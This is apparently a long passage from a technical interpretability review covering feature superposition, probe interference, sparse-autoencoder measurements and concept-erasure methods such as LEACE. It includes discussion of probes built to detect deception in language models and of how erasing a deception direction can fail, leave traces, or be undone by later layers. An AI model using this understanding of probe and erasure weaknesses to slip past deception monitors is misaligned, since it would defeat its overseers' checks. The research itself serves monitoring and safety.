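Suppose we want a probe $b$ for feature $i$ with a gain of 1, so that $\langle b,a_i\rangle=1$. Its squared responses to all $N$ features add up to $b^\top S b$, where $S=\sum_j a_ja_j^\top$. The probe that makes this total smallest is

$$b_i=\frac{S^{-1}a_i}{h_i},\qquad h_i=a_i^\top S^{-1}a_i .$$

The leverage of feature $i$ is $h_i$. The squared responses of a probe for feature $i$, summed over all features, total at least $1/h_i$. The probe's response to its own feature contributes 1, so the interference is at least $1/h_i-1$. A probe can read a feature of leverage 1 with no interference. At a leverage of 1/16, the squared responses to other features add up to at least 15.

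Borobia and colleagues trace this formula to a method Jack Capon published in 1969 for picking out a signal that reaches an array of sensors from one direction. The formula also matches the least-squares probe $\Sigma^{-1}a$, up to scale, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance and there is no residual noise.

The leverages of all features add up to $d$, whatever their directions, so one feature's leverage can rise only if the leverage of others falls. For example, if two of three features in a plane lie along the same axis and the third is perpendicular to it, the third has a leverage of 1 and the other two have 1/2 each. If the three are instead at 120° to one another, each has a leverage of 2/3.

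Adding up the interference for all features and dividing by the Welch floor gives

$$R=\frac{d}{N(N-d)}\left(\sum_i\frac1{h_i}-N\right).$$

Since the average leverage is fixed at $c=d/N$, the sum of $1/h_i$ is smallest when every feature has exactly that leverage, and then $R=1$. Otherwise the sum exceeds its minimum by

$$\sum_i\frac{(h_i-c)^2}{c^2h_i}.$$

If each feature has its best probe, distance from the floor therefore measures how uneven the leverage is. The three directions at 120° have $R=1$, and the arrangement with two features on one axis has $R=1.33$ (calculated). Features with very low leverage affect the ratio most, because $h_i$ is in the denominator.

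The comparison has to use the same kind of probe on both sides because the ratio depends on the probe. For a random dictionary with 16 times as many directions as dimensions, probes along the directions themselves give a ratio of about 1.067, while the best probes give almost exactly 1.

A safety team may have a direction $a$ that is not in the dictionary, such as one derived from pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. The smallest total squared interference from the dictionary is then $1/(a^\top S^{-1}a)$. The team should first remove from $S$ any entry that represents the same concept, or the calculation will count the concept as interference with itself.

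### Measurements on 40 matrices

Borobia and colleagues calculated $R$ for 40 published matrices from five model families. According to their abstract and results table, 24 are SAE decoders and 16 are MLP matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a small model that combines convolution with attention. Elsewhere they describe all 40 as SAE decoders. The MLP matrices contain the directions in which neurons write to the residual stream. As controls, they used another ten SAEs trained on a model with random weights.

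All 40 had more interference than random directions of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Directions | Ratio to the Welch floor |
|---|---|
| Random, in seven shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs on SmolLM2-135M with random weights, ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SAEs on the trained SmolLM2-135M, same layers | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| SAEs on Qwen3-8B, layers 4, 17 and 30 | 1.0812, 1.2018, 1.0178 |
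| SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, with 4,084, 32,768 and 65,536 entries | 1.0674, 1.0749, 1.0734 |

The SmolLM2 comparison is the most informative. Both sets of SAEs used the same training method and text, so the method alone does not produce uneven leverage. The unevenness depends on what the model has learned. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of very small models.

The distance from the floor depended much more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In the Qwen models, the middle layers were furthest from the floor and the deepest layers were closest, but the other model families did not follow this pattern.

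Borobia and colleagues worked from the matrices alone, so they could not remove dictionary entries that never fire. These entries don't affect what the SAE computes, but they change the leverage of all the others. They made up about 65% of the dictionary in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, so removing them, the first step of the procedure, could change the result considerably.

### Correcting the estimate at width 4096

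Qwen3-8B has the same width as the running example, and its SAEs have 65,536 entries, of which 50 are active on each token. At the Welch floor, 50 other active features of value 1 would cause typical interference of 0.107 on a probe. At layer 17, the ratio of 1.2018 raises this to 0.117. A random dictionary of the same size would have as much interference in a stream of about 3,440 dimensions, so the uneven leverage has the same effect as losing about 650 dimensions. The interference and dimension figures are all calculated.

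This small increase has a large effect on rare errors. If interference follows a normal distribution and affects all probes equally, the expected number of readings wrong by more than 0.5 rises from about 0.2 to 1.3 per token (calculated). The real number is probably higher, because the excess falls mainly on features with low leverage.

For a particular concept, its own leverage is more useful than the dictionary's mean of 1/16. With the same 50 active features, the calculated typical interference would be 0.154 for a concept with half the mean leverage (1/32), and only 0.028 for one with a leverage of 1/2.

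Leverage does not measure a probe's sensitivity to residual noise, so the length of each probe vector needs a separate check. If we stretched the space in one direction and adjusted every probe to match, all leverages would stay the same, but the probes could become much longer and amplify noise more.

### Why a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of efficiency

Random directions have nearly equal leverage and reach the floor without any training. A ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't show that training has found an efficient arrangement, although researchers have sometimes taken it as a sign of one.

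A dictionary can reach $R=1$ exactly and still be useless. Sixteen copies of the 4,096 coordinate axes make a dictionary with 65,536 entries, each with a leverage of 1/16, so $R=1$. But 16 features share each direction, and no decoder can determine which of them is active. The procedure therefore includes overlaps as well as leverage, since a table of nearest neighbours would show the duplicates.

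Training may give more room to features that matter or occur often, so a ratio above 1 does not show that the model wastes space.

The ratio $R$ can be much higher than in the 40 matrices. In small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained to minimise squared error, $R$ was between 18.6 and 32.3, and the worst features became unreadable as soon as two features were active. This happened because some features had very short representation vectors. Minimising the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, brought $R$ below 1.001. Even then, the networks did only modestly better than random directions. At a width of 200 with 400 features, every feature was linearly readable with up to eight active, compared with six for a random code.

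### When a linear probe is certain to fail

When feature $i$ has low leverage, the directions of the other features can reproduce its direction $a_i$ with weights whose squares add up to only $h_i/(1-h_i)$. If enough features are active, some weighted average of activations that contain feature $i$ then equals a weighted average of activations that don't, so no linear threshold can separate the two sets.

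For features that are on or off, failure is certain for some combination of at most $k$ features once

$$h_i\le\frac{(k-1)^2}{(N-1)+(k-1)^2},$$

as long as $h_i$ is no more than 1/2. In a dictionary of the same size as Qwen3-8B's, with perfectly even leverage, that point comes at 68 active features (calculated). The 40 trained matrices reached it 4 to 40 active features earlier than random directions of the same shape, at between 13 and 45.

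The formula can prove failure but not safety, so Borobia and colleagues go too far when they describe the random code as still safe where a trained dictionary has begun to fail. In one of their small networks, the formula guaranteed failure only from 11 active features, while the exact limit was about 4. Like the earlier guarantees, the result concerns only the worst combination of features.

### Estimating the number of active features

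The number of active SAE entries depends partly on a training choice. The Qwen dictionaries have 50 active entries per token and the Pythia ones have 64, because their training method keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was trained with a penalty on activity instead, averaged fewer than 300. At width 4096, the typical interference on a probe along a random direction is 0.11 with 50 active features and 0.27 with 300 (calculated). The uncertainty about $k$ therefore matters far more than the 20% correction for leverage.

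Because interference depends on squared values, the count should also weight each feature by its squared value. For example, ten features of value 3 and forty of value 1 cause as much interference as 130 features of value 1.

### Whether SAE directions are the model's features

Both $N$ and the leverages may be wrong if the dictionary does not match the model's features. SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn partly different directions. A broad feature in a small dictionary can also split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so $N$ seems to grow with the size of the SAE.

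Good scores on the usual tests do not show that an SAE has learned its directions from the model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which the directions of some SAEs barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, including tests of how well a written description of an entry predicts when it fires.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of sparse features, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should add to them. By analogy, a very small vocabulary for describing a street where every tree stands beside a pavement could save space by using one word for "tree beside pavement". But that word would be awkward for describing a tree alone, and separate words for "tree" and "pavement"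 are more efficient once both occur independently.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, as the theory predicts. So at least part of a dictionary seems to reflect the model. But the result may not carry over to the residual stream of a text-generating model, and the theory requires the SAE's $k$ to be roughly right.

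Token embeddings are easier to obtain than an SAE, but they are a poor substitute because one embedding may combine several features, as with Guha's estimate.

### Correlated features

Like the Welch floor, leverage ignores which features occur together. For given probes, the mean-square interference on probe $i$ over real inputs is

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{l\ne i}\langle b_i,a_j\rangle\langle b_i,a_l\rangle\,\mathbb E[z_jz_l],$$

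where $\mathbb E[z_jz_l]$ is the average product of two features' values. If the values are independent with mean zero, only the terms with $j=l$ remain, while correlations bring in the others. Anyone with an SAE can estimate these averages by running it on representative text.

Models may also arrange correlated features differently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage, and the network had to reconstruct the list from a much smaller vector, with a ReLU at the end. The features and their correlations were therefore known exactly.

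With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they returned when training penalised large weights. The months formed a circle, because January tends to occur with December and February and rarely with August. No month was perpendicular to the others, but a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

Interference can be helpful in such an arrangement. The direction for "December" partly aligns with the one for "Christmas", so when both words occur, December strengthens the reading for Christmas. If a passage mentions all the months, their contributions almost cancel. The reason this works is easiest to see when the feature values vary in no more dimensions than the vector has. The network can then learn directions for which the interference on each feature is proportional to that feature's own value. These directions also need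 smaller weights than giving every feature a full-length vector, so a penalty on weights encourages them.

A probe partly measures the context. When "Beatles" occurred alone, the network hardly recovered it. In 81% of real passages that contained the word, the other words improved recovery. If a safety-relevant concept is represented similarly, a probe for it could look accurate on typical examples but fail when the concept appears in an unfamiliar setting.

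Rare features may also be harder to read linearly. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear decoder. These networks had only one task and far fewer dimensions than a language model, so Prieto and colleagues show that correlation can produce such arrangements, but not how common they are in practice.

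Clusters can be hard to spot in a table of pairwise overlaps because how they appear depends on row order. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proposes looking instead for the subspaces that groups of features share, on the grounds that features interfere only within a shared subspace.

### Concepts that share axes or need several dimensions

A few numerical quantities may look like a large set of features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network learned two coordinates for each city, and linear probes trained on some cities predicted the positions of others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When they kept only those two directions and replaced everything else with averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Without the two directions, it fell to 22%. Counting one feature per city would therefore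 give 1,000 features, even though the network mostly uses two directions.

The months in the word-compression network also form a regular shape, but for a different reason. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items occur together in the data, because if they do, the shape may come from correlated features in superposition. In the city task, no pair of cities appeared more than once, so the map must come from the coordinates the network needs for its task.

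Other concepts take up several dimensions, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a vision model that represents rabbits in a few dimensions, with the ears and the face at different positions. Another example is a walking wolf, whose representation moves through a small subspace as the animal walks.

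For concepts that span several dimensions, $k$ should count active dimensions. With random directions at width 4096, 50 active concepts produce a typical interference of 0.19 if each has a value of 1 along three dimensions, and 0.11 if each has a value of 1 along only one. An SAE that covers a curve with many separate directions also overcounts concepts, because each direction adds to $N$.

### Storing features and computing them

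Even if a stream has room for trillions of directions, the model must compute a feature before it can store it. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, a layer with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

features. The number of directions that fit, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the width.

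The proof works by counting tasks. In each task, every output feature is active when two particular input features are both active, and tasks differ in which pairs they use. An architecture that can perform all these tasks needs a different parameter setting for each one, so its parameters must contain enough bits to tell the tasks apart, which is about $m(2\log_2 m-1)$ bits for $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs. A layer with $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ parameters, and Adler and Shavit assume that each holds a constant number of bits.

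For a single 4096 × 4096 matrix in a network that makes no errors, this gives a limit of about 460,000 features with one bit per parameter and about 6 million with 16 bits. An MLP with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions contains about eight times as many parameters, so its limit is several times higher. The stream can also accumulate features from many layers. These totals are still far below the $3.5\times10^{13}$ directions that fit at an overlap of 1/16.

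The proof works for any activation function, even if at most two input features are active at once, and a similar limit applies to networks that make some errors. But the proof is about networks that could learn any task in the class. A particular set of features with a regular pattern may need far fewer bits, so a given model may still hold more features than the limit.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about $\sqrt m\log m$ neurons for $m$ features. Borobia and colleagues compare these networks with an earlier design by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues, which is known to work only up to about $n^{3/2}$ features, or 262,000 at this width, ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier design passes on slightly inaccurate linear readings and has to keep their errors small. Adler and Shavit's networks restore every feature to exactly 0 or 1 at each stage, so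 errors don't build up.

### Single-purpose neurons

Two results from late 2026 suggest that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) finds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

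These findings concern neurons inside the MLPs, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual coordinates meaningful. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates. Balsam also describes MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a different tool that looks for subspaces.

Superposition remains in the residual stream even if every MLP neuron represents only one concept. With four neurons per dimension, an MLP in a model of width 4096 has 16,384 neurons, each of which writes along its own direction. The root-mean-square overlap between these directions is at least 0.0135 (calculated from the Welch bound). If a neuron represents one concept when positive and another when negative, it writes both along the same line, with an overlap of 1.

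The neurons may, however, provide a better dictionary than an SAE for the features that MLPs write. Their directions are part of the model, so they do not change with an SAE's size or random starting values. Among the 16 MLP matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured, the one closest to the floor had a ratio of 1.0083. A dictionary of neurons would still omit what attention modules and token embeddings add to the stream, and any concept that several neurons represent together.

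## Erasing concepts without damaging others

A team that has found a direction for deception may want to remove it, either to test whether the model relies on the concept or to stop later layers from using it. The simplest method is to project the direction out by subtracting each activation's component along it. When a stream holds more features than dimensions, other features also have components along that direction, so the projection removes part of them too.

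### The cost of projecting out a direction

Let $v$ be a unit vector along the erased concept's representation vector. The projection replaces $x$ with $x-\langle v,x\rangle v$. By Pythagoras, a feature that overlaps $v$ by $\rho$ keeps

$$1-\rho^2$$

of its squared length, and a probe along its representation vector reads the same fraction of its old value. At the typical random overlap of 1/64, the loss is 0.02%. At 0.13, the cosine Anthropic found between unsafe code and "hateful", it is 1.7%, and at 0.5 it is 25% (all calculated).

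In a tight frame, the squared overlaps with any unit vector add up to $N/d$, so every erased direction costs the dictionary the same total. With 65,536 features at width 4096, that total is 16. The erased feature accounts for 1, and the others share the remaining 15. Erasing $r$ perpendicular directions costs $rN/d$ in total, so a typical unrelated feature loses

$$\frac rd$$

of its squared length. This is about 2.4% for 100 directions and 24% for 1,000. If the erased directions overlap one another, $r$ is the dimension of the subspace they span.

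Probes can compensate for the weaker signal with a higher gain, but this also amplifies the interference. If the directions are random, erasing 1,000 of them has the same effect on interference as narrowing the stream from 4,096 to 3,096 dimensions. Typical interference from 100 active features rises from 0.156 to 0.180 (calculated).

Erasure damages closely related concepts much more than the average concept. A feature that overlaps each of ten erased perpendicular directions by 0.3 loses 90% of its squared length. Erasing a single concept may also require removing many directions. Boxo and colleagues found nearly 100 for deception in one model.

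### A linear eraser cannot spare every feature

A linear map $P$ that leaves $d$ linearly independent representation vectors unchanged must be the identity, so it erases nothing. The vectors form a basis, so every activation is a weighted sum of them, and $P$ maps that sum to itself. If the other features span the space, as they almost certainly do when $N$ is much larger than $d$, no linear map can remove a concept exactly and leave all the other features unchanged.

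An eraser that removes one direction can leave at most a $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace unchanged. If every set of 4,096 features from the 65,536 is linearly independent, the eraser can leave at most 4,095 features unchanged. It must then change at least 61,440 features besides the erased one (calculated), although it may change many of them only slightly.

A feature's leverage $h_i$ determines the least possible damage to the others. Let $M=I-P$ be the part that the eraser subtracts. To remove feature $i$ completely, it must satisfy $Ma_i=a_i$. With $S=\sum_j a_ja_j^\top$ as before, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

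$$1=\lVert MS^{1/2}S^{-1/2}a_i\rVert^2\le h_i\sum_j\lVert Ma_j\rVert^2 .$$

The squared changes to all features therefore add up to at least $1/h_i$. The erased feature contributes 1, which leaves at least $1/h_i-1$ for the others. This is also the least interference that a probe for feature $i$ can have, because the best eraser is

$$x\mapsto x-\langle b_i,x\rangle a_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the best linear probe. It reads the feature and subtracts that amount of its representation vector, so whenever another feature disturbs the reading, the eraser subtracts the wrong amount. Concepts that are easy to read linearly are therefore also cheap to erase.

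Some definitions of erasure are even stricter. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures a concept's strength by the cosine between the activation and the concept's vector. It defines ideal erasure as setting one concept's strength to zero while keeping all the others unchanged, though it notes that actual methods may disturb the others. If the other concept vectors span the space, their strengths determine the activation's direction, so no linear or nonlinear edit can meet this definition. But a change in another concept's reading is not always damage, since removing deception also removes its interference with the reading for fiction.

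A nonlinear edit can remove one feature without changing the values of the others. It identifies which features are active, sets the target to zero and rebuilds the activation from the rest. In the earlier example of two features on one axis, with $x=z_1-z_2$, replacing $x$ with $\min(x,0)$ removes the first feature and preserves the second, as long as the two are never active together. In a language model, this requires a dictionary whose entries match the concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) shows that some SAE entries have similar activation values for different concepts. It therefore proposes suppressing an entry strongly only at values distinctive of the target concept, and more gently elsewhere.

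### Sparing chosen features

An eraser can spare a particular feature exactly if the probe that sets the amount to subtract does not respond to that feature. Let $u$ be the unit vector to spare and $v$ the one to erase, with $\langle u,v\rangle=\rho$. The eraser

$$x\mapsto x-\langle b,x\rangle v,\qquad b=\frac{v-\rho u}{1-\rho^2},$$

removes $v$ because $\langle b,v\rangle=1$, and leaves $u$ alone because $\langle b,u\rangle=0$. It is called an oblique projection, because it need not move activations at right angles to the subspace where they end up.

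Oblique projections amplify some activations. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any linear map that preserves $u$ and removes $v$ must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac1{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

The part of $u$ perpendicular to $v$ has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Since the map sends everything along $v$ to zero, it has to turn this shorter vector into $u$, which requires an amplification of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The eraser above achieves this minimum, which is 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99 (calculated), and it can amplify residual noise by the same factor. At an overlap of 1, it is impossible to erase $v$ and preserve $u$.

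Allowing small errors helps little when the overlap is large. Suppose an eraser must remove $v$ completely without stretching any vector to more than twice its length. If $u$ and $v$ have an overlap of 0.99, a second inequality from Samanta and colleagues implies that the eraser changes $u$ by at least 72% of its length (calculated).

The same method can spare several features, but it then damages the rest more, because $b$ grows longer, just as a probe does when it cancels interference. At width 4096, sparing 2,048 random directions doubles the average squared damage to every other feature, and sparing 4,095 would make $b$ about 64 times as long (calculated).

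Another option is to make the features less entangled. Miller and colleagues trained their SAE with a penalty on overlaps between features, then used it to replace one feature with another while Gemma 2 2B solved word problems. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. They tested 12 features for first names on 3,960 examples and report that a stronger penalty made the interventions more isolated.

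The Welch bound limits how much the penalty can reduce changes to other features. If the dictionary entries have unit length and an edit changes one feature by $\delta$, the squared changes in the other features' readings sum to at least about $27\delta^2$, averaged over the choice of edited feature. The penalty can still help if most of these changes fall on features that are inactive in the texts of interest.

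### Why projecting out the probe vector can fail

Erasing a concept requires removing its representation vector, which may differ from the vector a probe uses to read it. Projecting out the probe vector guarantees only that this probe reads zero. If the angle between the two vectors is $\theta$, the representation vector keeps $1-\cos^2\theta$ of its squared length.

In the earlier example, the representation vectors were $(1,0)$ for deception and $(0.5,0.866)$ for fiction, and the probe vector $(1,-0.577)$ read deception without interference from fiction. Projecting out this probe vector turns the deception vector into $(0.25,0.433)$, exactly half the fiction vector. The probe then reads zero on everything, but deception remains in the stream, where it looks like fiction at half strength. If we instead subtract the *deception* vector, scaled by the probe's reading, we remove deception completely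 and leave fiction unchanged (all calculated).

The angle can be much larger in a language model. In Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues found an angle of 84.7° between the probe vector for birth years and the direction that changes the model's predictions. Projecting out the probe vector would therefore leave 99% of that direction's squared length (calculated).

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by training another probe after each projection and removing its vector as well. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, an early language model. This removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, almost half, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label. Their own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

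### How LEACE works

LEACE is designed to make a concept linearly unpredictable, meaning that no linear predictor does better than one that ignores the activation. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so when the means are equal, its average output is the same for every class. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

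Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between the activations $X$ and the labels $Z$. A linear map $P$ turns it into $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so erasure succeeds exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0 .$$

This condition says what $P$ must remove but leaves open how it treats everything else. Of all the maps that satisfy it, LEACE changes the activations least on average:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[X]).$$

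Here $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in the whitened space that covary with the label, and $W^+$ undoes the whitening.

For a yes-or-no concept, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a single vector $c$, and if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb E[X])}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}\;c .$$

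The fraction is the output of a least-squares probe with a gain of 1 along $c$. LEACE therefore has the same form as the best eraser in the dictionary calculation, but uses the covariance of real activations in place of the matrix $S$. It removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and at most $k-1$ dimensions for a concept with $k$ classes.

Belrose and colleagues give an example of why oblique projection changes a representation less than orthogonal projection. Let $x_1$ and the label $z$ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let $x_2=x_1+z$. An orthogonal projection sets $x_2$ to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE, which uses an oblique projection, sets $x_2$ equal to $x_1$. This removes only the label, for a mean squared change of 1.

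The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only data distributed like the data used to fit the eraser. It also doesn't protect other concepts. If deceptive examples in the fitting data are more often fictional, $c$ includes part of the fiction direction, and LEACE removes that part as well. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, where gender and profession are correlated, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

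### Erasing a concept from every layer

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to keep a concept out of a whole network. An edit at one layer changes the statistics of all later layers, so they fit the erasers in order, passing the edited activations to the next layer before fitting its eraser. Erasers fitted to the unedited model and then applied together may leave some of the concept behind.

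They erased part-of-speech information from seven language models this way and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table shows the prediction error for four of the models in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL is an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection, and the random control removes a random subspace of the same rank.

| Erasure at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
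|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |

The random control agrees with the estimate of $r/d$. It removes fewer than 20 dimensions, which is under 0.5% of LLaMA 7B's width of 4096 but about 2% of Pythia 160M's 768, and only the smaller model does noticeably worse. Erasing part of speech does far more harm, so the models seem to depend on it. But SAL raises the error much more than LEACE while erasing the same linear information, so part of that increase must come from damage to other features. LEACE may also damage other features, since the error it causes in Pythia 12B exceeds the 2.66 bits a model would score from word-piece frequencies alone.

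In early experiments, LEACE amplified activations at certain layers of some models until the calculation failed. SAL did not have this problem, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues fixed LEACE by mixing its projection with SAL's just enough to stop the total variance from rising. The mixture still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ also satisfies it.

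### Erasing several concepts at one layer

LEACE can erase several concepts at once if $\Sigma_{XZ}$ has a column for each label. For $m$ yes-or-no concepts it removes at most $m$ dimensions, so erasing 100 concepts removes at most 2.4% of the dimensions in a stream of width 4096.

Erasing several concepts one after another, in any order, gives the same result as erasing them all at once, as long as each eraser is fitted to activations that the previous ones have already edited. Each step projects onto a subset of the linear readings kept by the previous step, so the result depends only on the final subset. Later steps cannot bring back an earlier concept, because activations that have zero covariance with a concept still have zero covariance with it after any linear map.

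If all the erasers are fitted to the original activations, the later concepts can survive. Take two unit vectors with an overlap of $\rho$ and project out the first. The second concept's vector has now changed, so projecting out its old direction leaves a remainder of length

$$\rho\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 0.43 at an overlap of 0.5 (calculated). Canizales and colleagues avoid this by finding the closest vector that is perpendicular to all the erased concept vectors at once.

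Erasing each concept separately also does not erase their combinations. After "deception" and "weapons" are each erased, a linear probe may still predict "deception about weapons", because the stream's covariance with the product of two labels can be nonzero even when its covariance with each label is zero. To rule this out, the eraser must treat every combination as its own class. Twelve yes-or-no concepts have 4,096 combinations, so this could require removing up to 4,095 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions (calculated).

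Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, erased large sets of grammatical labels together from a small transformer trained to translate sentences and convert them into logical formulas. They had found subnetworks in it that correctly handled about 91% of sentences of an unfamiliar type. When they used LEACE at every layer to erase all the labels marking where phrases begin and end, accuracy dropped almost to zero. This suggests that the subnetworks rely on phrase structure, although erasing so many labels may also damage other information.

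### Features that share an axis

Two features that point in opposite directions are the worst case for a linear eraser. Samanta and colleagues studied this case in 30 small autoencoders, which compress 16 features into four dimensions and reconstruct them through a final ReLU. The opposite features are called A and B. Each of the 16 features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others.

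They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that an input with B scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.502 but raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041 (calculated from the distribution of feature values), so erasing B made A's output useless as well. Just projecting out B's direction had almost the same effect. This doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover the preservation of A.

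Retraining only the output layer to suppress B lowered the output's AUROC for B to 0.504 and left the error on A at 0.020. But this only hid B, since a linear probe of the four-dimensional vector still detected it with an AUROC of 0.867. Resetting one bias in the output layer to its old value also raised the output's AUROC for B to 0.820.

Further training on other features can nearly erase a feature. Starting from these models, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, this time letting the representation change. The length of B's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. B was independent of the other features, so it only added interference to their outputs, and shortening its vector reduced their errors. When B was absent from the training inputs, its vector did not shrink.

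A linear probe then detected B with an AUROC of only 0.508, but a nonlinear probe based on decision trees reached 0.718. Adding noise at 10% of the activations' original size lowered the nonlinear probe's AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was detectable but easily disrupted. These are tiny networks with artificial features, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

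### Erased information can return

Later layers may recover a concept that an edit has removed from one layer's linear readout. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, observed this in AION-1, a transformer of width 768 that processes galaxy images and brightness measurements. They erased a measure of how spread out a galaxy's light is, which the model uses to estimate redshift, a proxy for distance.

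A linear probe predicted this measure with an $R^2$ of 0.903 after the first of the model's 12 blocks. LEACE removed one dimension and reduced the $R^2$ to zero, but it rose to 0.909 after the next block's attention module, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

The eraser's guarantee applied to the average activation over all of a galaxy's tokens. Attention weights tokens unevenly, so it may have picked up information that the average did not show, or turned a nonlinear trace into a linear one. Information about the measure was also spread widely across the first block. A probe of the best single attention head had an $R^2$ of 0.767, and a probe of the other 11 heads had 0.771.

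The recovered information did not fully replace what LEACE had removed. At the end of the network, the $R^2$ of a linear probe for redshift fell from 0.918 to 0.865, a loss about five times as large as with an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. Testing only the edited layer would have missed the recovery, and testing only the later layer might have suggested that the edit had done nothing.

According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), retraining can also restore knowledge that existing methods erase, partly because those methods edit the MLPs and leave the token embeddings unchanged. In tests on 18 concepts, adding embedding edits to existing methods reduced the accuracy regained through retraining by up to 33%.

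### Nonlinear traces

LEACE only equalises the averages of the classes, so they can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety labels, one at a time, from a middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the erased label, and its accuracy averaged about 18 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. The gap varied widely, and linear methods were already enough to erase sycophancy.

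Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. It allows movement only along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, which is meant to disturb other concepts less. The best version first applies LEACE and then a second linear projection that reduces differences in spread. It could keep the accuracy loss on a control concept to at most 3 points in 37 of 39 cases, and average leakage in those cases fell to zero. A version without the restriction on direction met that limit in only 30 cases and left an average of 9.8 points of leakage.

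Erasure was harder when the erased concept was correlated with the control concept, as gender was with profession. When damage to profession was limited to 1 point, gender became unpredictable in only 3 of the 13 models. Raising the limit to 5 points increased that to 12. Each language-model test also measured damage to only one control concept, which provides little evidence about the thousands of other features in the stream.

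Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a linear edit, an orthogonal projection, that gives the classes the same overall distribution. The user chooses how many dimensions to remove. Removing more can hide more nonlinear traces of the concept, but each extra dimension also removes, on average, another $1/d$ of the squared length of unrelated features.

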